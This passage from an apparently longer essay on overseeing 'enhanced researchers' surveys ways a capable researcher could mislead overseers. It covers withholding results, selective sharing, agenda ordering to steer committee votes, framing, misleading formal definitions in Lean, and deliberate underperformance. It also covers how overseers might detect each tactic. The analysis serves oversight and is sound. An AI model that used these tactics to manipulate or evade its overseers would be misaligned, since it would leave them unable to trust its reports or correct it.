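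Overseers also can't suspect anyone of hiding the answer to a question they haven't thought of. So they will probably be best at spotting gaps in routine work, where they know what a complete report looks like, and worst at spotting them in the new areas they wanted enhanced researchers to explore.

Rappoport also shows that a researcher who withholds results does better if the overseer thinks they are more likely to be someone who reports everything. Yudkowsky and Soares want to choose visibly altruistic people. That should make withholding rarer, but it would also make overseers less suspicious of missing results, which would help anyone who had only seemed altruistic.

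### How well do people interpret silence?

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested unravelling with 324 people, mostly students, in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired people at random and showed one of them, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the number truthfully or say nothing. The other person, the receiver, then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Everyone knew these rules, so all the conditions for unravelling held.

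Some participants kept the same role throughout, and others switched roles at random. One of the groups that switched was also told the secret number after every round, even if the sender had hidden it.

| | Theory | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | Any share | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 100% | 42% | 43% | 50% |
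| Senders who reported a 3 | 100% | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 100% | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 100% | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average hidden number | 1 | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 1 | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Senders hid most of the 1s and more than half of the 2s. Receivers realised that hidden numbers tended to be low but not how low, and without feedback they guessed about half a point too high. In the group with fixed roles, a sender with a 1 could raise the average guess from 1.25 to 2.24 by hiding it. When Jin and colleagues asked receivers how often senders had reported a 2, the average answers were between 27% and 32%, well below the true rates. Receivers therefore overestimated the chance that a hidden number was a 2. Many people who hid numbers shrewdly as senders were still too trusting as receivers.

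Over time, feedback after each round nearly eliminated the mistake. In the last 15 rounds, receivers with feedback guessed 1.50 on average when the hidden numbers averaged 1.46. Receivers with fixed roles and no feedback were still guessing 2.18 on average when the hidden numbers averaged 1.59. Towards the end, Jin and colleagues showed some participants how often senders in their session had reported each number, but this didn't improve their guesses. Raising payoffs tenfold in a separate task didn't make receivers' mistakes significantly less costly either.

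Feedback worked when the receivers learned the hidden number within moments, dozens of times, but an overseer can't count on that and may never find out what a researcher withheld. Professional regulators do have more experience and more reason to be careful than the participants, who were playing for about $27 each, including a fee for turning up. But it's unclear how much better regulators would do, since higher payoffs didn't help much in the laboratory.

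### Misleading people with other people's findings

A sender in the laboratory had only one number to hide, but a whole field of science produces many results, and some point the wrong way by chance. Someone who passes on only those can push readers towards a falsehood. American tobacco companies tried this in 1954, when their research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed the studies favourable to cigarettes. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner built a computer model in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) to find out what this tactic could achieve on its own.

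As in Holman and Bruner's model, the scientists are honest and want to know which of two treatments is better. The old one works half the time. The new one works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but for all the scientists know, it might work only 45% of the time. Each scientist starts with a random opinion. Those who favour the new treatment try it on a few patients every round, and all of them update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, using their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with. Policymakers run no tests but listen to some of the scientists. They start out sceptical, on average giving the new treatment a 25% chance of being better. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and sends the policymakers only those in which the new treatment worked less than half the time. All of these results are real, and the propagandist has no influence on the scientists.

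Under a wide range of conditions, the scientists all become more than 99% sure of the truth while the policymakers become almost certain of the opposite. Without the propagandist, the policymakers would have followed the scientists after a short delay. (Weatherall and colleagues left out the runs in which the scientists themselves got it wrong, which were at most 10%.)

Suppose 20 scientists each try the new treatment on ten patients every round. By bad luck, it works for fewer than five patients in about 26% of these tests. Each success multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.55/0.45, or 11/9, and each failure divides them by the same ratio, so only the difference between successes and failures matters. The average test has one more success than failures, so a policymaker who listens to five scientists hears of five extra successes a round. The propagandist adds about five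 unlucky tests, with about 16 extra failures between them. The resulting 11 net failures cut the policymaker's odds to about a ninth each round.

A policymaker who began 25% sure that the new treatment is better would, after eight average rounds, put the chance at about one in a hundred million. Over the same rounds, an undecided scientist who swaps results with two colleagues would become 99% sure that it is better. A policymaker would have to listen to at least 16 of the 20 scientists to move towards the truth.

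Larger tests give the propagandist far fewer misleading results to share. With 100 patients in each test, about 13% of tests would mislead, and with 1,000, fewer than one in a thousand would. A bigger difference between the treatments also helps the policymakers. Adding scientists may not help, because if each policymaker still listens to the same number of them, the main change may be that the propagandist has more misleading results to choose from. Even well-meaning selection does some harm. When Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reported one result for each side, the policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly.

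### Is it better to share results or produce them?

Tobacco companies also paid for their own studies and published only the ones that helped them. Weatherall and colleagues call this "biased production". They use "selective sharing" for passing on only the favorable results of other people's studies. In their model of biased production, the propagandist tests the new treatment as honestly as any scientist but publishes only the tests that go against it.

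How much this achieves depends on how the propagandist divides up the patients. With 1,000 patients and a treatment that works 55% of the time, the averages are:

| Patients per study | Studies run | Studies published | Extra failures published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 450 | 450 |
| 10 | 100 | 26 | 79 |
| 100 | 10 | about 1 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | almost none | almost none |

The propagandist should therefore run the smallest studies that readers will take seriously. Producing evidence is still expensive. Even with ten-patient studies, the propagandist would need 200 patients a round to match the selective sharer in the earlier example, as many as all 20 scientists use together. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that selective sharing is often more effective, especially in a large field with a hard problem. It is also cheaper, and readers can't dismiss the studies as industry research.

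An overseer can defend well against both tactics by insisting that experiments be repeated, which makes it much harder to mislead people with chance results. If a ten-patient test came out below half by bad luck, only about a quarter of repeats of the same size would do so again, and a repeat with 1,000 patients would almost certainly expose the fluke. But repeating experiments does nothing to reveal a solid result that the researcher has kept back.

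### Are the misled policymakers rational?

The policymakers in Weatherall and colleagues' model apply Bayes's rule to each result, but they can count a result twice if it reaches them from both a scientist and the propagandist. They also ignore that someone chose what to send them. Weatherall and colleagues are therefore too generous in describing them as updating rationally on all the evidence available to them.

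Weatherall and colleagues defend the double counting as realistic because repetition does make evidence more persuasive. When they removed it, the propagandist was weaker, particularly against policymakers who listened to many scientists, but the overall pattern was similar. In the example with 20 scientists, however, a policymaker who discarded the repeats would need to listen to only nine scientists instead of 16.

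Ignoring the selection is a more serious mistake. A policymaker who knew that there were 20 scientists, and that the propagandist forwarded every unfavourable test, could count those tests. There would be about five a round if the new treatment were better and about ten if it were worse. Five unfavourable tests would then be good evidence for the treatment, and the propagandist would do better to send nothing. Weatherall and colleagues mention that policymakers might allow for filtered evidence, but leave this for future work. Their model therefore shows what selective sharing does to people who take each result at face value, not that it can fool fully rational people. The receivers at Harvard behaved more like people who take results at face value.

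Still, the policymaker can learn from the count only if they know how many tests there were. Ten scientists testing a worse treatment would also produce about five unfavourable results a round, so a policymaker who didn't know whether ten or 20 scientists were at work would learn very little. People can find out roughly how many laboratories work on a disease, but the enhanced researcher may be the only one who knows how many experiments they ran last month, unless someone makes them register each one in advance.

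### What went missing from the antidepressant trials

Drug companies must register a trial with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if they plan to use it to get a medicine approved, so researchers can check the FDA's files for trials that no journal published. Erick Turner's team did this for 12 antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), which covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. According to the summary in NEJM Clinician, the FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive and 36 negative or questionable. Journals had published 37 of the positive trials but only 14 of the others.

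Medical Xpress (2008) reports that 33 of the 36 trials were either missing from the journals or written up as if they were positive. Since 22 were missing, 11 of the 14 published ones must have been written up that way. A doctor who read every published trial would therefore have seen 48 of 51 presented as positive, or 94%, when the true share was 51%.

If the 11 articles had matched the FDA's conclusions, 37 of the 51 published trials would have been positive, or 73%. So the missing trials raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%, and the write-ups raised it from 73% to 94%. The two effects were almost equal, but only the first came from holding back whole results. The figures don't show whether companies withheld the missing trials or journals rejected them.

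The effect on the drugs' apparent strength was smaller. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, a later analysis of the same trials, found that the drugs' benefits were smaller in the FDA's data than in the published data, by between 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) and 41% for nefazodone. Fluoxetine's benefit fell even though all of its trials were published, because articles can also leave out individual analyses. Doctors who relied on the journals would have overestimated how well these drugs worked, but they would have been right that the drugs worked.

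Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for newer antidepressants and found that the bias had shrunk but not disappeared.

### The graphite measurements of 1940

In 1940 physicists at Columbia University in New York held back a single correct figure that was potentially far more important than any of the missing antidepressant trials, each of which was one uncertain result among dozens. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard hoped to build a nuclear reactor from uranium and graphite. Graphite slows neutrons, which helps them split uranium, but it would be useless if it also absorbed too many of them. Fermi and his colleague Herbert Anderson measured the absorption and found that each carbon atom presents a target of about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres to a slow neutron, which was small enough for a reactor to be feasible. Szilard wanted to keep the figure from Germany, and Fermi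 disliked secrecy but agreed not to publish it.

Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured roughly twice as much absorption, which seemed to rule graphite out. Impurities in his graphite probably caused the high result. A boron atom absorbs slow neutrons about 200,000 times as readily as a carbon atom, so one boron atom for every 200,000 carbon atoms would double the absorption. The German project relied on heavy water instead, most of it from a single plant in Norway that saboteurs and Allied bombers attacked. In the popular version of the story, the Columbia figure would have alerted Bothe to his mistake, so Szilard's secrecy deprived Germany of its best chance of a reactor.

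Some historians doubt this. Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, points out that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had recognised the problem of impurities and told the army about it. The army decided that purifying enough graphite would be too expensive, while heavy water seemed obtainable. In 1942 it also concluded that nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the war, and the project never received resources close to those of the American one. If Walker is right, publishing the figure would probably have changed little, because the Germans already knew about the problem of impurities.

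Holding back results can also reveal that secret work is under way. By 1942 American physicists had largely stopped publishing on nuclear fission. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. He could infer this because he had studied fission himself and knew what American physicists should have been publishing.

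## Can the order and wording of correct findings change a decision?

A researcher who reports every result still has to choose their order and wording. The order can matter because committees usually vote on one question at a time instead of comparing all the findings at once, and voting theorists have shown that the sequence of questions can decide the outcome. Wording can matter too, since psychologists have found that two accurate descriptions of the same facts can lead people to opposite choices.

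### The flying club

In the 1970s the economist Charles Plott and the lawyer Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to choose its fleet of aircraft. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they recall that discussion had narrowed the options from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly. The club would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Members couldn't vote on a few hundred fleets at once, so someone had to break the decision into smaller questions. Levine and Plott had a chance to shape the agenda. They found out what the other members wanted and arranged the questions to lead to the fleet they favoured themselves, and the club chose it.

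A smaller club, with invented preferences, shows how this can work. Its 60 members have to choose six or seven planes, either all identical or mixed. They form three groups of 20:

| Group | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six identical | Seven mixed | Seven identical | Six mixed |
| 2 | Six mixed | Seven mixed | Six identical | Seven identical |
| 3 | Seven mixed | Six identical | Seven identical | Six mixed |

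Suppose members vote for whichever answer keeps their favourite fleet possible. If the chair asks about size first, groups 1 and 2 vote for six planes, and groups 1 and 3 then vote for identical ones. If the chair asks about type first, groups 2 and 3 vote for a mixed fleet, and groups 1 and 3 then vote for seven planes. Changing the order reverses both answers. Asking about size first also leads the club to buy six identical planes, although 40 of its 60 members would prefer seven mixed ones.

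The chair has to predict how people will vote on a question like "six or seven?" when each answer covers several fleets. If members voted to avoid their least favourite fleet instead, the two orders would swap results, so asking about size first would lead to seven mixed planes and asking about type first would lead to six identical ones. Plott and Levine's model therefore includes some members who vote for the answer with their favourite fleet, some who avoid the answer with their least favourite, and some who compare the average value of the fleets under each answer.

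One success in a flying club could have been luck, so they also ran committees in a laboratory. They paid each member according to the option the committee chose, so they knew everyone's preferences, and they tried different agendas on committees with the same preferences. They concluded that controlling only the agenda appears to be enough to control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances", but that nobody yet knew how wide the range was.

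Later experiments let a participant choose the order. In Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, committees voted on a known series of proposals, one at a time. Members traded votes in a way that favoured early proposals. Chairs who could choose the order used it in their own favour. The other members hardly punished them, because the chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members did. An enhanced researcher who was generally helpful might get away with a self-serving order for the same reason.

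### Where can a chain of votes lead?

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that a chair who sets the order of votes can, in theory, have almost unlimited power over the result. For example, suppose a city council of three has to decide how much to spend on flood barriers and on restoring wetlands. Ann wants to spend £40 million on each. Ben wants £50 million for barriers and £40 million for wetlands, and Cora wants £40 million for barriers and £50 million for wetlands. Given two budgets, each member prefers the one closer to their ideal on a graph of barrier spending against wetland spending.

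The current plan is £43 million for each, which is close to what everybody wants. Ann and Ben would both like £40 million for wetlands, so the plan is £3 million too high for them. A plan that is £2 million too low, at £38 million, suits both of them better, and they outvote Cora. The same trick works with any two members. Draw a line through their ideal budgets, and the current plan has a mirror image on the other side that is exactly as far from both of them. A proposal slightly closer to the line than the mirror image will therefore win both their votes. A chair can use this again and again:

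| Vote | Barriers (£m) | Wetlands (£m) | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current plan | 43 | 43 | |
| 1 | 43 | 38 | Ann and Ben |
| 2 | 51 | 46 | Ben and Cora |
| 3 | 30 | 46 | Ann and Cora |
| 4 | 43 | 59 | Ben and Cora |
| 5 | 43 | 22 | Ann and Ben |
| 6 | 67 | 46 | Ben and Cora |
| 7 | 14 | 46 | Ann and Cora |
| 8 | 43 | 75 | Ben and Cora |

After eight votes, the council spends £75 million on wetlands, although none of its three members wanted to spend more than £50 million. All three prefer the original plan to this outcome, yet each proposal won a majority and everyone understood what they were voting for.

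More majority votes could take the council from almost any point on the graph to almost any other, even one that every member likes less. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) showed this by extending the earlier result to a much wider range of preferences. The exceptions are rare cases where one option beats or ties with every other.

### Why outcomes tend towards the centre

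The theorem doesn't limit how many votes the chair may need. In *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) calculated how far each vote can move a committee. They used the yolk, which is the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the members' ideal points on either side. Its centre is roughly the middle of the committee's opinions, and its radius, r, measures how far the committee is from having an option that no other can beat.

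One vote can move the outcome at most 2r further from the centre, so k votes can move it at most 2kr. In the council example, the yolk is the circle that just fits inside the triangle formed by the three ideal budgets. Its radius, r, is about £2.9 million, so the chair can move the outcome at most £5.9 million further from the centre per vote, or £47 million in eight votes. The chain in the table moved it £32 million. If the yolk shrinks to a single point, the chair can't move the outcome outward at all.

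From any starting point, a chair can reach any more central outcome in one or two votes. Moving outward takes proposals that swing back and forth more and more widely, as the council's wetlands budget did when it went from £59 million to £22 million in one vote. A rule against large changes would therefore make it harder for the chair to move outward. In an example from Feld and colleagues, r is 1 and no proposal may differ from the current policy by more than 6. At a distance of 2 from the centre, the chair can still move outward by the full 2r in one vote. At a distance of 10, the chair can move less than a third of that, and at 30, at most a tenth.

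Real committees limit the chair in other ways too. To steer the outcome, the chair has to know everyone's preferences, and members have to vote for changes that barely benefit them. British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the existing policy into the last vote, so a proposal can win only if a majority prefers it to that policy. Feld and colleagues also expected the yolk to be small in most real committees and probably to shrink as members join, so a council of three is close to the best case for the chair.

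### Does it help if voters look ahead?

So far the voters have treated each vote as if it were the last. In the invented flying club, group 2 could do better by looking ahead. When the chair asks about size first, a vote for six planes leads to six identical ones, group 2's third choice, while a vote for seven leads to seven mixed planes, group 2's second choice. If group 2 votes for seven, the club gets seven mixed planes whichever question the chair asks first.

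When the majority's preferences go round in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, looking ahead can limit the chair's influence but not remove it entirely. If the chair has to announce the whole sequence in advance, and each new proposal faces the winner of the previous vote, the outcome can be at most 4r further from the centre than the starting point. For the council, that is under £12 million, however many votes the chair schedules. But *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that real legislatures often use other kinds of agenda, and that the setter's influence grows again if these are allowed, even when voters are strategic.

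People also have to learn to look ahead. In laboratory committees that Catherine Eckel and Charles Holt ran in the 1980s, members did not vote strategically at first, even when they knew one another's preferences. They started to after repeated meetings. A committee that decides a technical question once won't get that practice.

### A setter who can wait and see

Most older theory assumed that the agenda setter fixes the sequence of proposals in advance. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) lets the setter choose each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. Voters in the model look ahead perfectly. The setter is more flexible but can't commit to later proposals, so it isn't obvious who gains from the change.

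In their example, there are four policies, W, X, Y and Z. The setter likes W best, then X, then Y, and Z least. Policy Z is in force, and there will be three votes. The voters' preferences could look like this:

| Voter | Best | | | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

All three voters prefer Z to W. The setter still gets W, and working backwards from the last vote shows why.

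1. In the last vote, the setter proposes whatever they like best among the policies that can win. From Z that is Y, from Y it is X, and from X it is W.
2. In the vote before that, suppose Z is still in force and the setter proposes Y. If Y passes, the last vote will turn it into X. If it fails, the last vote will turn Z into Y. A majority prefers X to Y, so the proposal passes and the final outcome is X. By the same reasoning, if Y is already in force, the setter proposes X and the final outcome is W.
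3. In the first vote, the setter proposes Y. The voters know that passing it leads to W and rejecting it leads to X. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they pass it.

Voters 1 and 3 aren't making a mistake. They would rather keep Z, but voters 2 and 3 would abandon it for Y in the last vote. If the setter had to fix the sequence in advance, X would be the best outcome they could get from these voters.

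This works under a condition called manipulability, which means that for every policy other than the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority of voters strictly prefer. Ali and colleagues prove that if this condition holds and there are enough rounds of voting, the setter gets their favourite policy wherever the process starts. If the number of policies is finite and nobody's preferences contain ties, one fewer round than the number of policies is enough. If the condition fails, the setter can't get their favourite from at least one starting point.

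How often the condition holds depends on how many separate issues are at stake. With one issue, such as a single budget, it usually fails, because the setter can't improve on anything between their own ideal and the middle voter's. With two, it fails whenever the setter's ideal lies outside the area spanned by the voters' ideals, so a setter who wanted to spend £75 million on wetlands couldn't count on getting it if Ann, Ben and Cora looked ahead. With three or more, it almost always holds, so the setter gains by adding a third issue to the package, even one already settled the way they like. It also holds whenever the setter can attach payments or local favours to a proposal, and three votes are then enough under simple majority rule.

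The argument needs a deadline. If the committee can always reconsider, each voter has to worry about what a concession will lead to, and in earlier models this severely limits the setter. The argument from payments also fails if some voter has a veto. The distance limits that Feld and colleagues found still apply in a weaker form. In the real-time model, each policy must beat the one before it, so each vote can move the outcome at most 2r further from the centre. If a committee mostly agrees, a setter with extreme aims will need to hold a great many votes.

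### From legislatures to research

A committee that relies on enhanced researchers could easily end up in this position. Suppose it has adopted a verified design for a vaccine factory, and researchers then submit another. The members check that its cost and output are as described, vote on whether to switch, and wait for the next submission. The researchers can time each submission to suit whichever design is currently adopted. All the designs work, and the committee has compared each one correctly with its predecessor. *No Way Out* (2025) notes that academic committees, boardrooms and legislatures vote in similar sequences. Technical designs also tend to differ in at least three ways that people care about, such as cost, safety and speed, and projects have deadlines.

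The main difference is that a legislator can propose any budget by writing down a number, while a researcher needs a working design for every proposal in the sequence. The council's eight votes would have required eight real designs, some of them absurd. With only a few options, manipulation is possible under some sets of preferences but not others, so the researchers might not have the design they need. They would have more to choose from if they were much more productive than anyone else, or if they had already influenced which problems got worked on. They would also have to withhold finished designs until the right moment, and a committee that suspected this could refuse to decide until it had seen them all.

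The analogy is weakest when a single overseer has consistent preferences. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, so no chain of improvements can lead them to something they like less. If they can always switch, they will end up with the best option they were shown, whatever the order. But order can still matter if switching is expensive. For example, an overseer who first adopts a design they value at £7 million will not switch to one they value at £9 million if switching costs £3 million.

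One person's preferences can also go round in a circle. In 1954 the economist Kenneth May reported asking 62 students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time, who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Each partner beat the next on two of the three qualities, so these students were in effect choosing whichever partner won on more qualities. An overseer who compares technical options by counting how many criteria each one wins would be open to the same manipulation as a committee.

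### Two hundred saved or four hundred dead

Wording can influence even an overseer who sees all the options at the same time. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that was expected to kill 600 people. They gave 152 people a choice between two programmes:

- Under programme A, 200 people will be saved.
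- Under programme B, there is a one-third chance that all 600 will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will be.

Of these people, 72% chose A. Another 155 people read the same story with the programmes described in terms of deaths. Under programme C, 400 people will die. Under programme D, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 will. Only 22% chose C, although its outcome is the same as A's. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people tend to avoid risk when thinking about gains and accept it when thinking about losses.

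The effect has replicated well. In the 2014 Many Labs project, researchers repeated the experiment in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people and found a difference in the same direction, about half as large as in the original.

A committee vote can enlarge a difference like this. Suppose nine people decide by majority vote without discussing the question, and each is as likely to choose the certain programme as Tversky and Kahneman's participants were. The committee will choose it about 92% of the time if it reads about lives saved and about 3% of the time if it reads about deaths. If the individual rates are 62% and 36%, which is closer to the replicated effect, the committee's rates are about 77% and 19%. Discussion would probably change these figures, since one member might restate the deaths as lives saved for everyone else.

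Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from the effects of wording. In 1982 Barbara McNeil, Tversky and two colleagues asked patients, doctors and business students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery gives a better chance of surviving for five years, but some patients die during or soon after it. When the figures showed how many patients would survive, 18% of people chose radiation, compared with 44% when the same figures showed how many would die. The doctors were affected about as much as the others.

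Researchers disagree about whether people in these experiments are irrational. "200 people will be saved" could mean exactly 200 or at least 200, and "400 people will die" could mean at least 400. If people read the numbers as "at least", the programmes are different, and people are right to prefer A to C. The psychologist David Mandel found in 2014 that most people read the numbers this way, and that the effect disappeared when the problem specified exact numbers. In 2016, Valerie Reyna and two colleagues reported that the effect persisted after such clarification. If Mandel is right, an overseer could defend against this kind of wording by insisting on exact and complete descriptions. But the researcher would still have caused the misunderstanding with a sentence that a fact-checker would pass.

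The effect of wording is also usually smaller than in the disease problem, where both programmes save 200 people on average and there is little other reason to prefer one. Rewording would be very unlikely to make people choose a programme that saved 50 people over one that saved 500. Wording matters most when the options are close, as they were in the competition that HAWK dropped out of.

### Can a theorem be misleading?

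Mathematics is not fully safe from this, even though persuasive wording has no effect on a proof checker. People have to write the theorem in a formal language before a computer can check it, and they read the result back in ordinary words. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture from 2026, explains that the checker establishes only that the proof proves the formal statement. It can't check whether that statement matches what the author meant or what readers will take it to mean.

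The lecture's example is a theorem named "primes_are_odd". Its formal statement is about a number that is both prime and equal to 4. No such number exists, so anything is true of it, including that it is odd, and Lean accepts the proof. Someone who read only the name and saw that the proof had passed would think they had learned something about prime numbers.

A definition can hide the problem better than an impossible condition can. Lean's mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, a harmless convention that saves mathematicians from constantly treating zero separately. Suppose a researcher defines the cost per life saved as a programme's cost divided by the number of lives it saves. A programme that costs £50 million and saves nobody then has a cost per life saved of zero, and the researcher can rigorously prove that no programme has a lower one. The definition looks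 like the one anybody would write, so an overseer would have to know about the convention to see what was wrong.

This convention has caused trouble in honest work. The lecture describes a project that used Lean to check a paper about building every function on a scientific calculator from a single operation. The square root of x can be written as the exponential of half the logarithm of x. Lean's library also defines the logarithm of zero as zero, so this formula makes the square root of zero equal to 1. The team treated such values as undefined and handled zero separately. They also labelled some other results as depending on a condition that nobody had shown could be met, although the proofs would have passed without the label.

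People can catch these problems by reading the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof. They can look up each definition it depends on, try those definitions on simple cases such as zero, and ask someone who hasn't seen the original to translate the statement back into ordinary language. Lean can also list the axioms a theorem relies on. This reveals an assumption added as an axiom, but not a definition with an unexpected meaning.

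This worked for the Riemann hypothesis because the formal statement used familiar concepts and experts had vetted it before the proof existed. It is harder when there are too many statements to read. According to the lecture, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system translated about a million competition problems into Lean for its own training, and another project translated 1.64 million. It is also harder when the concepts are new. If an enhanced researcher proved that a system was "controllable" under a definition they had just invented, the overseer would have to decide whether the definition matched what other people meant by the word.

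## Can anyone tell deliberate low effort from inability?

An overseer can inspect a slanted study or an oddly defined theorem, but has little to inspect when a researcher reports eighteen months of dead ends on a cheaper hydrogen membrane. Like a 0 from Alice's box, the report could mean that the problem is too hard or that the researcher is withholding the answer. The researcher may also have deliberately avoided looking in the right place.

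Each solution raises the minimum ability that an overseer can be sure of, because it proves that the researcher was able to solve the problem. A failure doesn't prove that the researcher was unable to, so no number of failures establishes a maximum.

### How suspicious is a failure?

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a researcher is holding back on a problem, in which case the researcher will certainly fail. Honest researchers also fail at most hard problems. OpenAI's October release, for instance, covered only about 9% of the problems that the company gave its model. If honest researchers do equally well, then out of 1,000 researchers, 100 hold back and fail, and 819 of the other 900 try and fail. The chance that someone who failed was holding back is 100 in 919, or 10.9%, so seeing the failure barely changes the overseer's original estimate.

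The result depends heavily on how often an honest researcher would succeed. The last column assumes that someone who holds back does so on all five problems.

| Honest success rate | Chance of holding back after one failure | After five failures |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 11% | 15% |
| 50% | 18% | 78% |
| 90% | 53% | Over 99.9% |

An overseer can catch someone who fails at everything by setting easier problems. But people know most about how often honest effort succeeds on problems that ordinary researchers can already solve, and those problems don't require an enhanced researcher.

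Failures that cluster in one area are more informative. Suppose a researcher usually solves 30% of the problems they get, and works on 20 in each of four areas. They solve about six in each of the first three areas and none in the fourth. Bad luck would produce 20 straight failures only about once in 1,250 times. (The groups have to be large. An overseer who sorted 100 such problems into 20 areas of five should expect three or so areas without a single solution.)

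Even with luck ruled out, the researcher may be either holding back in the fourth area or bad at it. If the overseer initially gave holding back a 1% chance and inability a 10% chance, the 20 failures raise those chances to 9% and 90%. Another hundred failures would leave the odds at ten to one in favor of inability, because failures are equally likely under both explanations.

To judge deliberate low effort more likely than inability, the overseer needs evidence that a blind spot wouldn't explain. For example, the researcher might solve problems that need the same skills but serve a different purpose, or the failures might have begun in the week the overseer announced what the results were for. Success by another equally able team would also help because it would prove that the problem was soluble, though the researcher might still have missed the answer honestly.

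### Paying for the work that people can measure

Some low effort is a predictable response to how an overseer rewards people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Teachers paid for their pupils' test scores, for example, will spend more time on what the tests cover and less on encouraging curiosity or teaching clear speech.

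The same thing could happen to a researcher who divides her week between proving theorems, which a computer can check, and looking for dangers that nobody has thought of, which no one can measure. She does some of the second unpaid because she enjoys it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best bonus for an hour on proofs is

b = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + R)

where B₁ is the value to the overseer of an extra hour on proofs and B₂ the value of an extra hour looking for dangers. Each extra hour on proofs takes k hours away from the search. R is larger when the measure of proofs is noisy and when the researcher dislikes risk, and it can be zero.

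Suppose R is zero, an hour of proofs is worth £100 and an hour of searching is worth £150. If k is 0.4, the best bonus is £100 − £60, or £40, well below the value of the proofs. If k is 0.8, the best bonus is £100 − £120, or minus £20, so the overseer should if anything discourage proofs. In this way the model explains why some employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their workers would respond to a bonus.

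An overseer who accepts only checkable work, and rewards researchers by how much of it they produce, is in effect paying a high bonus for proofs. A researcher's search for dangers will then look weak, and the overseer might wrongly conclude that she has no talent for it or is sabotaging it. The overseer can check for this mistake by putting her back on a flat salary and seeing whether her search improves.

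### Why people hide how fast they can work

Good work can also bring a penalty later. In *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, Cardella and Depew (2016) describe how workers paid a fixed sum per item hold back because they expect management to respond to high output by raising targets or cutting the rate. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Suppose a worker can make 120 parts a day at £1 each, but if she makes more than 100 in a day, the firm will cut the rate to 75p from the next day. On a two-day job, making 120 parts each day earns her £120 and then £90, a total of £210. If she stops at 100 on the first day, she earns £100 and then £120, a total of £220. Her output on the first day is then the same as that of someone who can make only 100.

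The firm could promise never to cut the rate, but Cardella and Depew note that it can break that promise indirectly, for example by reclassifying the job. A researcher who finishes a year's project in a week has similar reasons to worry about next year's targets. Workers who expect a rate cut also keep better techniques to themselves, according to Carmichael and Macleod (2000) in *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect*.

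The most famous evidence comes from Western Electric's Hawthorne plant near Chicago, where researchers watched 14 men wire telephone equipment in a separate room from November 1931 to May 1932. Management's target was 7,312 connections a day, but the men considered 6,000 to 6,600 a proper day's work, depending on the equipment. They mocked anyone who did much more, or punched him on the arm. Talking About Organizations' *Management & the Worker* describes this as a norm the workers enforced on one another.

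The researchers had also tested the wiremen's intelligence and dexterity. The slowest wireman ranked first in intelligence and third in dexterity, while the fastest ranked last in intelligence and seventh in dexterity. Output was therefore a very poor guide to what these men could do. Their reasons for limiting output are harder to establish. They talked about rate cuts, which none of them had experienced, but this was the Depression and they may well have feared finishing the available work too soon. Brannigan and Zwerman (2001) report in *The Real Hawthorne Effect* that senior executives almost suppressed the official account because its claims about management in the wiring shop alarmed them so much.

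The sociologist Donald Roy got closer by working as a drill operator in a machine shop for almost eleven months in 1944 and 1945. He published his account of output restriction there in 1952. Operators were guaranteed 85 cents an hour however little they produced. On easy jobs they could earn far more, but they agreed not to go above about $1.25, for fear that management would retime the job. On jobs where they had no hope of earning much above 85 cents, many saw no point in hurrying and slowed right down. Roy's own earnings clustered near the ceiling and well below it. In *Manufacturing Consent*, Michael Burawoy described working in the same factory thirty years later, when operators still observed a ceiling, by then 140% of the standard rate.

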